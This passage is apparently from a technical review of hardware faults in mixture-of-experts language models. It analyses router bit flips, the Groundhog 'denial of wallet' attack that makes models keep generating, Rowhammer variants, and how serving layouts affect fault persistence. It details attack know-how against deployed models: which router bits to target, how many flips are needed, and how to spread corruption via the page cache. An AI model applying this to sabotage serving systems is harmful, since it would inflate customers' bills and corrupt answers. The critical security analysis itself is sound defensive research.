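The wrong selections caused only 2.7% of the increase in loss, and the errors in the weights caused the rest. Sakthivel and colleagues conclude that an expert just outside the top eight does nearly the same job as one just inside it, though they ran this test only on OLMoE.

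*HDA-MoE* (2026) reports a similar result for single layers. The experiment replaced one selected expert with one that had just missed selection, kept the original share, and compared the layer's output before and after. When the replaced expert was not the top-ranked one, the two outputs had an average similarity of 0.949 across four models, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Replacing the top-ranked expert changed the output more.

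Mixtral seems less tolerant. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test in *EAC-MoE*, using 3-bit compression. Mixtral's perplexity rose from 3.84 to 4.17 with the original weights and the compressed model's expert selections, and to 4.65 with compressed weights as well. Measured by loss, the logarithm of perplexity, the wrong selections alone produced 43% of the total increase. In an older DeepSeek model with 16 billion weights, they produced 39%.

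Part of the gap between 2.7% and 43% comes from the method. Chen and colleagues also made the model use the compressed model's scores, so each expert's share of the output was wrong too, and 3-bit compression causes larger errors than 4-bit. Mixtral's design probably matters as well, because it uses only two experts per token. One wrong choice replaces half of what the layer computes, compared with an eighth in OLMoE. Each wrong choice should therefore do more damage in a model with few, large experts.

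These experiments are a fair guide to a fault that shuts an expert out, because the next expert in the ranking takes over, but a poor guide to the flip from 0.02 to 1,311. That flip gives the whole output of the layer to one expert, perhaps one that is wrong for the token, and removes the top-ranked expert, which matters most, instead of swapping two similar experts at the bottom of the list. If $h_j$ is positive for half the tokens, this happens to half of them, in every request, until someone reloads the weights.

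Random faults in the router pose little overall risk. Few random flips hit the router, most of those barely change a routing score, and the one test of router faults found a loss of about 2%. These findings don't limit the damage an attacker could do by choosing which bit to flip.

### Misrouted tokens can slow the whole server

A router fault can also slow a model down. Large mixtures often use expert parallelism, which places different experts on different GPUs. The GPUs combine their results after every mixture layer, so if a fault sends too many tokens to one expert, the other GPUs have to wait for the one that holds it.

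Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RepetitionCurse*, measured how harmful this kind of crowding can be. They caused it without changing any weights, using prompts that repeated one token thousands of times. The vectors that reached the router were almost identical, so it sent nearly all of them to the same few experts.

They also worked out the worst possible imbalance. Each token needs k expert computations, so with D GPUs, the fair load per GPU is k/D. A GPU that holds $E_d$ experts can receive at most min(k, $E_d$) computations per token. The busiest GPU's load is therefore at most

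$$\frac{\min(k, E_d)}{k/D}$$

times its fair share. With Mixtral on eight GPUs, each GPU holds one expert, and the limit is 1 / (2/8) = 4. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 16 experts on each of eight GPUs, so one GPU could hold all eight of a token's experts, and the limit is 8.

The table shows how much longer users waited for the first token of an answer when half or all of the requests were repetitive prompts, compared with the same server handling ordinary requests.

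| Model | GPUs | Half of requests repetitive | All requests repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 | 1.07× | 1.23× |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 1.61× | 2.48× |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 | 1.12× | 1.22× |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32 | 1.53× | 2.15× |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 8 | 1.10× | 1.20× |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 16 | 1.45× | 1.97× |

The delays grew as the operator spread the experts over more GPUs, because each GPU's fair share of the work was then smaller and easier to exceed. They stayed well below the theoretical limits, partly because the crowded experts were often on different GPUs, which split the extra work. On eight GPUs, the share of requests that missed a response-time target rose from 1% to between 1.4% and 13.6%, depending on the model.

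A single router fault should slow the model much less than the repetitive prompts did, because it affects one layer and the prompts crowded the experts in all of them. Suppose a flip makes Mixtral's router select one particular expert for every token. On eight GPUs, that expert's GPU would process 100% of the tokens in that layer instead of 25%, so the layer could take up to four times as long. Mixtral has 32 layers, so the total time in mixture layers would rise by at most 3/32, or about 9%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on eight GPUs, the busiest GPU would do about 1.8 times its fair share in one layer of 48, adding less than 2%. Users would probably notice wrong answers before the delay.

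A fault outside the router might cause worse crowding. An exponent flip in an early layer can put the same enormous number into nearly every token's vector, leaving little else after normalisation. The vectors would then be almost identical, as with the repetitive prompts, and the routers in all later layers would tend to send them to the same experts. This prediction combines the two effects and has not been tested. The answers would be useless in any case, but the slowdown would also affect users whose requests run in the same batch.

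Noisy hardware can have a similar effect. *ROMER* (2026) examines analog chips that do arithmetic inside the memory, where small physical imperfections disturb many weights at once. The noise made the model, which normally uses its experts evenly, rely on fewer of them and behave like a smaller dense model.

Operators can reduce crowding by moving busy experts to different GPUs. DeepSeek's load balancer does this using recent traffic, and Huang, Wang and colleagues give ten minutes as an example interval. That is slow against an attacker who keeps changing prompts but fast enough for a memory fault, which sends tokens to the same expert for as long as it lasts. But moving experts doesn't help Mixtral on eight GPUs, because each GPU already holds only one expert.

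## Deliberate flips in the router: the Groundhog study

Random faults in a router do little harm on average, but an attacker chooses his targets. The only published experiment with deliberate router flips seems to be *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, which Lin and colleagues released in August 2026. (They are not the group behind GPUHammer and GPUThor, whose first author is also called Lin.)

The Groundhog attack makes a model keep writing after it should have stopped. Many providers charge by the token, so longer answers raise the customer's bill, a harm the researchers call "denial of wallet". BitHydra does similar damage by changing the output matrix, which dense models have too, while Groundhog flips bits in the router. Its premise is that a few experts run mostly when an answer is about to end, so a model whose router can't select them will have trouble stopping.

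### Which experts run at the end of an answer

To find these experts, Lin and colleagues ran 1,000 sample texts through each model. Every text finished with the end token. For each expert they compared two activation frequencies:

$$\tau = f_{\text{end}} - f_{\text{other}}$$

Here $f_{\text{end}}$ is the share of end tokens for which the router selected the expert, and $f_{\text{other}}$ is the share for all other tokens. An expert that runs for 90% of end tokens and 5% of other tokens has a shift of 0.85, while one that runs for 25% of both has a shift of zero. Shared experts run for every token, so the researchers compared the size of each shared expert's contribution instead. They report that as few as ten texts gave stable results.

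A large shift doesn't prove that an expert controls stopping. A model selects the end token while it processes the token before it, but the formula counts the experts that run at the end token's own position. If the software followed the formula literally, it found experts that process the end token after it has been written. *OpenMoE* (2024) reports that the routers in an early open mixture-of-experts model always sent a given token to the same expert, whatever the context. In such a model, some expert would have a large shift for the end token, just as another would for the word "can".

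Lin and colleagues don't publish the frequencies of individual experts, so the better evidence comes from switching experts off. They chose which ones in two ways:

- **One layer:** they found the single layer where switching off the experts with the largest shifts lengthened answers most. They switched off as many as the router normally selects for a token, which is two in Mixtral-8x7B and six in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.
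- **Whole model:** they took the experts with the largest shifts across all layers, between 16 and 40 depending on the model.

### Switching experts off by hand

The researchers first tested the idea without bit flips. They set the chosen experts' scores to minus infinity, so the router never selected them and other experts took their places. They gave four models 100 examples of each of four tasks: sorting news articles by topic, judging whether a text is positive or negative, summarising chats, and answering questions about a passage. They cut answers off at 1,024 tokens. For comparison, they switched off 50 experts at random.

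The table gives the average growth in answer length.

| Model | Experts switched off | News topics | Sentiment | Summaries | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 50 random | 685% | 188% | 149% | −9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 in one layer | 2,180% | 2,230% | 2,190% | 3,640% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37 across layers | 2,740% | 3,410% | 389% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 50 random | 215% | 1% | 30% | 155% |
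| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 in one layer | 28,200% | 1,830% | 21% | 217% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 16 across layers | 29,900% | 1,740% | 1,270% | 1,890% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 50 random | 68% | 125% | 6% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 in one layer | 38,100% | 5,820% | 79% | 10,000% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 40 across layers | 226% | 2,810% | 14% | 140% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50 random | −3% | 10% | 12% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 in one layer | 16% | 17% | 37% | 9% |
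| GPT-OSS-20B | 25 across layers | 556% | 468% | 177% | 445% |

The choice of experts matters. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, six chosen experts lengthened answers far more than 50 random ones on every task. For Mixtral, 50 random experts are a demanding baseline because they make up a fifth of its 256. But the claimed advantage of orders of magnitude over random experts doesn't hold for every model. In GPT-OSS-20B, the one-layer choice barely differed from the random one, and in Phi-3.5-MoE it did worse than the random one on summaries.

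The paper's headline figure, 5,912%, is the mean of the 16 one-layer results in this table, none of which involved bit flips. Two of the 16, both on news topics, account for 70% of the total, and the median is about 2,000%.

Percentages this large come from very short answers. Answers can't exceed 1,024 tokens, so one can grow by 38,100% only if it is normally about three tokens long, such as the name of a category. The method of averaging also matters. Switching off 16 experts in Phi-3.5-MoE lengthened its news answers by 29,900% in the main results but by 946% in an appendix that appears to repeat the test. The appendix gives the growth in average answer length, from 47 tokens to 497, while the main results average the percentage growth of each answer, which gives one-word replies much more weight.

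The share of answers that never reach an end token is a steadier measure than growth in answer length, which depends on the token limit. In the appendix, that share rose from 0–4% to 47–70%, depending on the task. For sentiment, it stayed near 70% at limits of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, while the reported growth in length climbed from 666% to 5,662%.

A customer's bill also grows by a smaller factor than the output, because the customer pays for the prompt too. Yan and colleagues, who developed BitHydra, quote 2025 prices for one OpenAI model of $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a request with a 100-token prompt costs about $0.0011 if the answer is three tokens long and about $0.042 if it runs to 1,024 tokens. The bill is 37 times as large for an output 341 times as long, which is still a serious loss for a company that sends millions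 of requests.

### What the bit flips achieved

Lin and colleagues then searched for router bits that would keep the chosen experts from running if flipped, and flipped them in software. They flipped three bits per expert, each in a different weight, for a total of 6 flips for two Mixtral experts and 111 for 37.

GPT-OSS-20B is an exception because its routers have biases, and the researchers flipped bits in those instead, but they don't say how many. Each expert has only one bias per router, so they can't have made three flips in three different weights here. One flip per expert would total 4 and 25 flips, and three would total 12 and 75.

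| Model | Experts | Flips | News topics | Sentiment | Summaries | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 | 6 | 202% | 110% | 1% | 39% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37 | 111 | 2,510% | 4,990% | 2,920% | 48% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 | 6 | 526% | 42% | 148% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 16 | 48 | 131% | 21% | 222% | 167% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 | 18 | 38,400% | 87,300% | 1,610% | 405% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 40 | 120 | 46,400% | 44,400% | 3,040% | 14,900% |
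| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 | not stated | 16% | 17% | 37% | 9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 25 | not stated | 556% | 468% | 177% | 445% |

In Mixtral's one-layer test, the flips were much weaker than switching experts off. On three of the four tasks, six flips lengthened its answers by less than switching off 50 random experts did. In Phi-3.5-MoE, 48 flips lengthened answers by no more than 222%, compared with 1,270% to 29,900% when the same 16 experts were switched off. Excluding DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the one-layer tests lengthened answers by an average of 3,382% with experts switched off and 99% with flips. Roughly doubling the length of answers is still harmful, but the effect is far smaller than the headline result.

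This gap makes sense because a flip in a router weight can lower an expert's score for one token and raise it for the next.

A flipped bias affects every token equally, which probably explains why the GPT-OSS-20B results and quality scores are identical in the two tables. A bias with a huge negative value excludes the expert as completely as minus infinity does, and the model always wrote its most likely token in these tests, so it would have produced the same text either way. Lin and colleagues call the match "near-manual performance". For every number to match exactly, every chosen expert must have dropped out completely, which they don't report checking.

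DeepSeek-V2-Lite is the exception. In seven of eight tests, flips lengthened its answers more than switching off the same experts did, although Lin and colleagues had described switching off as the upper bound. The flips may therefore have done other damage besides removing those experts. The 87,300% increase for sentiment means answers were 874 times as long, so nearly every normal answer must have been a single token and nearly every damaged one must have run to the limit. The paper's introduction gives the maximum as 87 times, apparently a decimal slip.

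### Whether the answers stay usable

Lin and colleagues say that the attack largely preserves the quality of the answers, based on the scores in the table. These are accuracy scores for the first two tasks. For summaries and questions, the score measures how many words the answer shares with a reference answer, from 0 to 1.

| Model | Condition | News topics | Sentiment | Summaries | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
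| Mixtral-8x7B | undamaged | 0.838 | 0.809 | 0.362 | 0.253 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 6 flips | 0.840 | 0.890 | 0.102 | 0.237 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 111 flips | 0.800 | 0.920 | 0.252 | 0.242 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | undamaged | 0.856 | 0.862 | 0.375 | 0.235 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 6 flips | 0.800 | 0.830 | 0.382 | 0.263 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 48 flips | 0.750 | 0.840 | 0.339 | 0.135 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | undamaged | 0.810 | 0.919 | 0.364 | 0.362 |
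| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18 flips | 0.380 | 0.020 | 0.117 | 0.021 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 120 flips | 0.160 | 0.000 | 0.025 | 0.081 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | undamaged | 0.800 | 0.940 | 0.199 | 0.049 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 experts | 0.800 | 0.940 | 0.177 | 0.044 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 25 experts | 0.790 | 0.880 | 0.065 | 0.045 |

The claim mostly holds for Mixtral on classification. With 111 flips, its answers became far longer on both classification tasks, while accuracy fell slightly on one and rose on the other. Its summaries got worse, especially with six flips, which cut the score by 72% while making the summaries only 1% longer. Phi-3.5-MoE also kept most of its quality, but its answers didn't get much longer.

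The claim fails for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. With 18 flips, its sentiment accuracy fell from 0.919 to 0.020. This is far below chance, so the damaged model almost certainly wasn't giving either label in a form the test recognised. With 120 flips, it scored zero. GPT-OSS-20B kept its classification accuracy, but its score on questions was so low before the attack that it could barely fall further.

Small differences in these scores mean little. Lin and colleagues report using 1,000 examples per task, but every classification accuracy after the flips is a whole percentage. That would be very unlikely with 1,000 examples, but it is what 100 would give. With 100 examples, chance can easily move an accuracy by four percentage points.

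Classification tests can also miss the damage from this attack. In one published sample, Mixtral with experts switched off correctly labels a news story as business, then invents a conversation in which two users argue about whether the story is about business or sport, and repeats it. A test that looks for the right label can count this output as correct. A customer would notice the nonsense if he read the output, but might miss it if a program extracted the label.

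The researchers also report perplexity as evidence of quality. It stayed below 10 in every flip test except those with 120 flips in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They don't specify which text they scored, but the undamaged models' perplexities, between 1.10 and 1.69, are too low for ordinary prose, which suggests that the text was the models' own answers. Repetition is easy to predict, so a model stuck in a loop can have very low perplexity. With 18 flips, DeepSeek-V2-Lite had a perplexity of 1.21 on questions, about the same as before the attack, while its score for the answers fell from 0.362 to 0.021.

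After 120 flips, DeepSeek-V2-Lite's perplexity reached 4,400 on news topics, 92,000 on sentiment and more than 5 million on the other two tasks. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the model's language broke down completely. They think the flips also disturbed router weights that the model needs for coherent text, and that the first few bad tokens then corrupted the rest of the output.

DeepSeek-V2-Lite doesn't rescale the selected experts' shares to add up to 1, which may have made this worse. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, switched off the least active half of the experts in each of the model's mixture layers. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 9.00 to 17.21 when they left the remaining experts' shares alone, and to 258,622 when they rescaled those shares to add up to 1.

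A router flip that gives one expert a share of 1 could amplify the layer's output in the same way. Mixtral's shares always add up to 1, so such a flip would make it use the wrong expert without amplifying the output. Nobody has tested whether this amplification happened in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

### Stopping or general damage?

Damaged mixture-of-experts models often loop, so endless answers don't show that an attacker has found the experts responsible for stopping. Jha (2026), in *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, removed three-quarters of the routed experts from a reasoning model with 122 billion weights and gave it 120 programming problems. On 44 of them, the model repeated itself word for word until it hit the token limit. It never did this with all its experts at the same 2-bit compression. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) identifies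 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1 whose removal led to repetitive output and a loss of reasoning ability. Removing three ordinary experts from one layer changed perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71.

The experts that Lin and colleagues picked may be important for many things, including stopping. In their tests, switching off 16 experts in Phi-3.5-MoE cut its accuracy on news topics from 0.856 to 0.076, so the damage went beyond a failure to stop. The best evidence that the chosen experts specifically affect stopping comes from DeepSeek-V2-Lite with six experts switched off in one layer. Its news answers grew by 38,100% while its accuracy rose from 0.810 to 0.970, so in that test the model lost the ability to stop but could still answer. On questions, however, the same change cut its score from 0.362 to 0.070.

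The Groundhog study lacks a control with an equal number of random flips in the same routers. The comparison with 50 random experts shows that the choice of experts matters when someone switches them off by hand. It can't show how much of the growth in DeepSeek-V2-Lite came from suppressing the chosen experts and how much from corrupting the router.

Other research makes it plausible that a few experts can govern a particular behaviour. Lin and colleagues cite work that links small groups of experts to other behaviours, including safety. *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking* (2025) reports that adjusting a few experts changed how reasoning models deliberate, and that the same experts mattered across several scientific subjects.

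### Coding agents and hidden reasoning

Lin and colleagues also tested two kinds of output that can be expensive, but in these experiments they switched experts off and flipped no bits. The study's claim to cover six models and three kinds of use therefore rests mainly on manual changes. They tested bit flips only on four models giving ordinary answers.

The first extension used Qwen3-Coder-Next as a coding agent, a program that alternates between planning and acting until it finishes a task. The researchers gave it ten small programming jobs, such as fixing a bug or renaming a class, with at most 25 steps and a new plan every three steps. When they switched off experts across the whole model, the agent used all 25 steps on every job and wrote about six times as many planning tokens in total as before. Switching off experts in one layer had no consistent effect.

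The plans stopped making sense. One ended in an endless multiplication of twos, and another in a numbered list with no text. A developer watching the agent would notice immediately, but one who left it running overnight would not notice until they saw the bill.

The second extension covered models that reason at length before they answer and mark the end of that reasoning with a special token. Switching off experts across the whole model lengthened the reasoning by 365% to 1,330% in GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the task, and by 204% to 271% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. In the worst cases, the model used up its token limit without giving an answer. Changes to a single layer again had little effect, adding at most 58% in GPT-OSS-20B and 6% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. In some models, stopping therefore seems to depend on experts in many layers, which makes it harder to disrupt with a few bit flips.

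### More flips than BitHydra

BitHydra and the Groundhog attack both targeted DeepSeek-V2-Lite. BitHydra needed 2 flips, while the Groundhog attack used 18 or 120 and wrecked the model's answers. BitHydra needed at most 4 flips in each of its ten models, nine of which were dense. Yan and colleagues also tried a cruder method of choosing bits on the nine dense models, which needed 3 to 26 flips. The Groundhog study gives flip counts for three models, ranging from 6 to 120, and the six-flip versions had modest effects.

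Lin and colleagues describe their attack as the first of its kind against mixture-of-experts models and don't cite BitHydra. That claim is wrong as stated, because the February 2026 version of the BitHydra paper already includes DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model. The Groundhog study's use of the router is new.

The flip counts in the two studies are comparable, but the percentages aren't, because the prompts, limits and averaging differ. The counts matter for an attacker using Rowhammer, who needs a suitable memory cell for every bit. If each flip has a 90% chance of success, the attacker gets both of BitHydra's flips 81% of the time, all 18 of Groundhog's 15% of the time, and all 111 of the Mixtral flips about once in 120,000 attempts. This exaggerates the difference, because a partial set would still have some effect, but 90% is also a generous assumption.

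Damage from BitHydra is also harder to notice than damage from a router flip, because BitHydra leaves the model's preferences among ordinary tokens unchanged. In the three dense models where Yan and colleagues checked the text, grammar errors rose to at most two per hundred words, and readability fell moderately in two. A router flip changes which experts process ordinary tokens too, so it can spoil an answer before the point where it should have ended.

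An attacker who can flip bits in the output matrix therefore has little reason to target the router for this purpose. Router flips would matter more if an operator protected only the output matrix, because they would bypass that protection.

### What the attack assumes

Lin and colleagues didn't flip any bits in real memory. They list this as a limitation, along with the assumption that the attacker has the model's weights and can flip the exact bits he wants. The attacker must also be a customer who takes turns with the victim on the same GPU. The weights of all six models are public, but sharing a GPU is a stricter condition. It rules out attacking a company that runs the model on its own machines, unless the attacker can get a program onto them.

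The simulations ran on A100 GPUs, which use a type of memory on which GPUHammer produced no flips. This doesn't affect the simulations, but the results don't show that a real attack would work on these GPUs. The researchers don't give the number format of the router weights, so readers can't tell how large the changes were or whether the same flips would work in a compressed version of the model. They argue that spreading a model over several GPUs wouldn't prevent the attack, but they didn't test this.

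The Groundhog study's list of models wrongly shows GPT-OSS-20B with 40 layers, while the model OpenAI released has 24. This error shouldn't affect the measurements, because the researchers ran the real model. The expert counts for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B match those that Cheng and colleagues give.

The chosen flips did far more harm than random router faults had done in earlier tests, at least in Mixtral with 111 flips and in DeepSeek-V2-Lite with 18. No other group seems to have published a replication of the study or a reply to it.

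## Where the weights lie in memory

The Groundhog attack needs to flip particular bits in particular routers, so it matters which memory holds them. The software that serves the model decides where each weight goes, how many copies of it exist and how long each copy stays in memory. Papers on serving systems describe these layouts but don't flip bits in them, and bit-flip studies don't compare layouts, so the effect of a layout on a fault has to be inferred.

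### On a single GPU

In FP16, Mixtral's 32 routers take up 64 KB each, or 2.1 MB in total, while one expert takes up 352 MB. Qwen3-30B-A3B has larger routers, at about 0.5 MB each in a 16-bit format, and much smaller experts, at 9.4 MB each.

In the GPUHammer study, Lin and colleagues found that the A6000 stores each 256-byte run in one row and puts the next run in a different bank. A Mixtral router is therefore scattered across memory in 256 pieces of 128 weights each. A row holds eight such pieces, and the other seven usually belong to experts because experts make up most of the model.

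Some software stores each expert separately, while other software fuses a layer's experts into one block so that the GPU can process them in a single operation. The software company Red Hat (2025) calls the fused design simpler and adequate for smaller models. Fusing changes the addresses of the weights but not how the model uses them, so a flip in one expert's part of the block still affects only the tokens routed to that expert.

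### On many GPUs

Larger models need several GPUs. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU some of the layers. Tensor parallelism splits every layer's matrices, so all the GPUs work on every token. Expert parallelism spreads the experts over the GPUs, often 32 or more, according to LMSYS's post on the SGLang serving software, *Elastic EP in SGLang* (2026).

Expert parallelism divides the experts among the GPUs, while every GPU can hold a full copy of the attention weights. The *Expert Parallel Deployment* documentation for vLLM, another serving program, gives an example with DeepSeek-V3 on eight GPUs.

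In *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with TARRAGON*, Zhang, Tam and colleagues (2026) run attention and experts on separate GPUs. Each attention GPU selects the experts for its own requests, which implies that every router is also copied to each attention GPU.

With eight router copies, a flip in one misroutes only the requests its GPU handles, or about an eighth of the traffic. Random faults are eight times as likely to hit a router copy, but each affects an eighth as many requests, so the expected damage stays the same. An attacker who wants to affect every customer has to flip the same bit in all eight copies.

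When an expert has only one copy, every GPU sends tokens to it, so one flip can affect requests from all customers.

### Copies of busy experts

A load balancer can keep heavily used experts from slowing the other GPUs by putting them on the same GPUs as less-used ones or by making extra copies of them. DeepSeek's balancer, EPLB, does both, and *CRAFT* (2026) describes it as widely adopted in serving software.

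EPLB gives each expert a number of copies in proportion to its recent traffic. Most versions then divide the expert's tokens evenly among the copies, according to *Efficient MoE Serving in the Memory-Bound Regime* (2025). Each copy therefore handles roughly the same number of tokens, so a flip in one copy of a busy expert affects about as many tokens as a flip in the only copy of a quiet expert.

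Suppose an expert receives 12% of the tokens and has four copies, one of them faulty. Each token then has a 3% chance of using the faulty copy. If the software chooses a copy independently for each token, a 100-token request has a 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 95%, chance of using the faulty copy at least once. Copying reduces the number of damaged tokens, but most long requests still use the faulty weights.

An attacker who wants to change an expert's output for every token has to corrupt all its copies. If a flip causes an error large enough to ruin a whole request, corrupting one copy is enough. Rarely used experts are easier to corrupt completely because they often have only one copy. *MoEless* (2026), for example, starts with one copy of each expert and adds more only for the most overloaded ones.

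Balancers also move weights while the model runs. EPLB does so every few minutes, according to *A Per-Step Load-Balancing Engine for Expert-Parallel MoE Serving* (2026). By default, vLLM makes no extra copies and rebalances every 3,000 steps, which is every two and a half minutes at 50 milliseconds per step. A step typically generates one token per request.

If the balancer moves a corrupted expert to another GPU or copies it, the wrong value goes with it, even if the new GPU's memory is sound. If the balancer overwrites the corrupted copy with clean weights, the fault disappears.

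Newer systems copy experts more often, and most send the weights separately to each GPU that needs them. *ISER-MoE* (2026) proposes sending one copy to several GPUs at once through the network switch, so corruption in the source would reach all of them together.

Zhang and colleagues keep idle copies of experts, called "shadow experts", in spare GPU memory, ready to take over if another GPU fails. They put the memory use at about 2.5 GB per expert for DeepSeek-R1. Each layer has 256 experts, and one 256th of the model's 671 billion weights is about 2.6 billion, so this figure probably covers one expert in every layer. A flip in a shadow expert has no effect until the expert takes over, which could be long after the attack.

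### Experts kept outside the GPU

An operator with too little GPU memory can keep rarely used experts in CPU memory or on disk and load them when the router selects them. Ma and colleagues, who added noise to Moonlight's experts, wanted to make this loading faster.

Weights don't change while a model is answering requests, so the software can discard an expert from the GPU and later reload it from the copy in CPU memory, which erases any flip in the GPU copy. The software discards rarely used experts most often, while the busiest may stay on the GPU for as long as the server runs. The routers also stay there because every token uses them. Loading experts on demand therefore mainly clears flips in rarely used experts, where they matter least.

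A flip in the CPU copy of an expert lasts longer than one in the GPU copy, because the software loads the error again each time it needs the expert. Rowhammer can also flip bits in CPU memory. Servers usually protect this memory with ECC, but Lin and colleagues note in the GPUThor study that attackers have defeated ECC in DDR3 and DDR4.

Rowhammer can't change the weights on disk, but reloading them may not read from the disk. The operating system keeps recently read files in spare CPU memory, called the page cache. A restarted program may read the weights from there and pick up any flip in the cached copy. Rebooting the machine clears the cache.

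### How long a fault lasts

If the software never reloads or moves a corrupted weight, the fault lasts as long as the server runs. In many serving systems, one hardware failure forces every GPU to restart and reload its weights, which also erases any flips. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of one failure every 7.9 hours in clusters of 1,024 GPUs. At that rate, the 80 Huawei processors in its experiments would have a failure about every four days.

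ReviveMoE avoids most of these restarts by keeping the weights on the surviving processors, which cuts recovery time from 83.1 seconds to 10.2. Tarragon, built by Zhang and colleagues, cuts it from about 64 seconds to 0.4 or less. Flipped bits on the surviving processors also remain, so faster recovery lets a silent fault last longer. Neither system would detect the flip, because both check for crashes and other obvious failures, and a GPU with one wrong weight keeps running normally.

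Software that resizes a deployment without a restart could also preserve a fault, depending on whether the new GPUs receive their experts from other GPUs or from the original file. vLLM (2026) added this kind of resizing for expert parallelism.

Reloading clean weights takes time. Li and colleagues took 40.6 seconds to replace one processor's attention weights with expert weights from disk. The alternative is to stop using the experts on that processor, which they tested in DeepSeek-V3 by preventing the router from selecting some of the experts in every layer. The table gives the average score on ten tests and the score on grade-school maths.

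| Experts removed | Average, most-used removed | Average, evenly spaced removed | Maths, most-used removed | Maths, evenly spaced removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 68.3% | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 1 in 32 | 68.1% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 63.5% |
| 1 in 8 | 66.3% | 66.8% | 54.0% | 58.9% |
| 1 in 2 | 54.2% | 63.1% | 11.1% | 52.3% |

If a model's experts are spread over 32 or more processors, losing one processor's experts barely affects scores on these tests. But most of the tests are multiple choice, so they don't measure whether the model still stops generating text when it should, which is the behaviour Groundhog attacks.

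Reloading the model restores the correct value but doesn't repair the weak memory cell. GPUHammer reports that a very large block of data landed on the same rows of the A6000 after every restart. A model that fills most of the card may therefore return to the same cells, where the attacker can flip the same bit again. With ECC on, the GPU retires a row after an error it can't correct and uses a spare row after the next reset.

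### The odds that a weak cell lies in a router

If an attacker can't influence where the weights go in memory, the chance that at least one weak cell holds part of a router depends on how many weak cells there are and how much memory the routers take up.

GPUHammer found eight weak cells in four banks, or two per bank. The A6000 has 12 memory chips with one or two channels each and 16 banks per channel, which gives 192 or 384 banks. The card has 48 GB of memory, and Mixtral's routers take up 2.1 MB, or about one part in 24,600. With 384 banks, the expected number of weak cells in the routers is

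$$\frac{2 \times 384}{24{,}600} \approx 0.03$$

With 192 banks, it is about 0.02. A count of 384 banks fits the researchers' measurements better, because they found 128 MB in each bank and the card has 48 GB. Mixtral in FP16 needs two of these cards, but the result is the same if both have equally many weak cells, because the routers take up the same total memory.

The chance that any weak cell lies in a router is roughly 3%, but the cell must also hold a useful bit. If flips are spread evenly, one weak cell in 32 can change the top exponent bit from 0 to 1, and the chance falls to about 0.1%. Two of GPUHammer's eight flips were of this kind, and that rate would give 0.8%.

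The figure of two cells per bank is an assumption extrapolated from about 1% of one card. It also rests on a small sample of eight flips, which a true average of one to four per bank could easily have produced. GPUThor reports that the older method found 22 flips in four banks of an A6000, which raises the expected number in the routers to 0.09. The same method found 658 flips on the A5000, which raises the expected number to about 5.

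Stronger attacks change the result far more. The table shows the same calculation with the GPUThor paper's flip counts, all for an A6000 with ECC off.

| Attack | Weak cells per bank | Expected in Mixtral's routers | Expected to inflate a router weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 2.0 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| GDDRHammer | 94.8 | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| GPUThor | 14,311 | 220 | 7 |

Under GPUThor, Mixtral's routers would probably contain several dangerous cells by chance alone. Qwen3-30B-A3B's routers are 12 times as large in the same format, so they would contain about 80. These estimates are somewhat too high because the researchers hammered each row with four data patterns and counted every cell that flipped under any of them. Real weights are a single fixed pattern, so fewer cells would flip.

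Groundhog needs to flip particular bits, so an attacker can't rely on chance. About one bit in 75,000 can flip on an A6000 under GPUThor, and only about half of those flip in the right direction, so any given router bit has about a one in 150,000 chance of flipping as needed. The smallest Groundhog attack on Mixtral used six flips. Other bits might work nearly as well, but an attacker is unlikely to find six suitable ones by luck.

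These odds don't apply to an attacker who can influence placement, as GPUHammer assumes. His chances depend on how reliably he can place the victim's data on a weak cell, and Groundhog lists the work of memory placement among the things it didn't measure. An attacker who has taken over the GPU's page tables can write to any address, so he doesn't need the weights to lie on a weak cell.

### Whether more GPUs stop the attack

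Lin and colleagues argue in the Groundhog study that spreading a model over several GPUs doesn't make the attack infeasible. Under pipeline parallelism, each router stays whole on one GPU, so the attack needs no extra flips. Under tensor parallelism, several GPUs may have copies of the same router, and the attacker would have to flip the same bit in each. Eight copies would raise the number of flips from six to 48 for Mixtral and from 111 to 888 for the larger version.

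They suggest that the attacker could instead corrupt the page cache that all the copies load from, so that one set of flips reaches every GPU. They cite earlier fault-injection work that used this idea, but they didn't test it or any other part of the argument.

The pipeline argument gives the right number of flips but omits that the attacker must share the GPU that holds the target router. If the layers are spread over eight GPUs and he lands on one at random, he has a one in eight chance of reaching a given layer. The whole-model version of the attack has to alter routers in many layers, so he would have to reach several GPUs.

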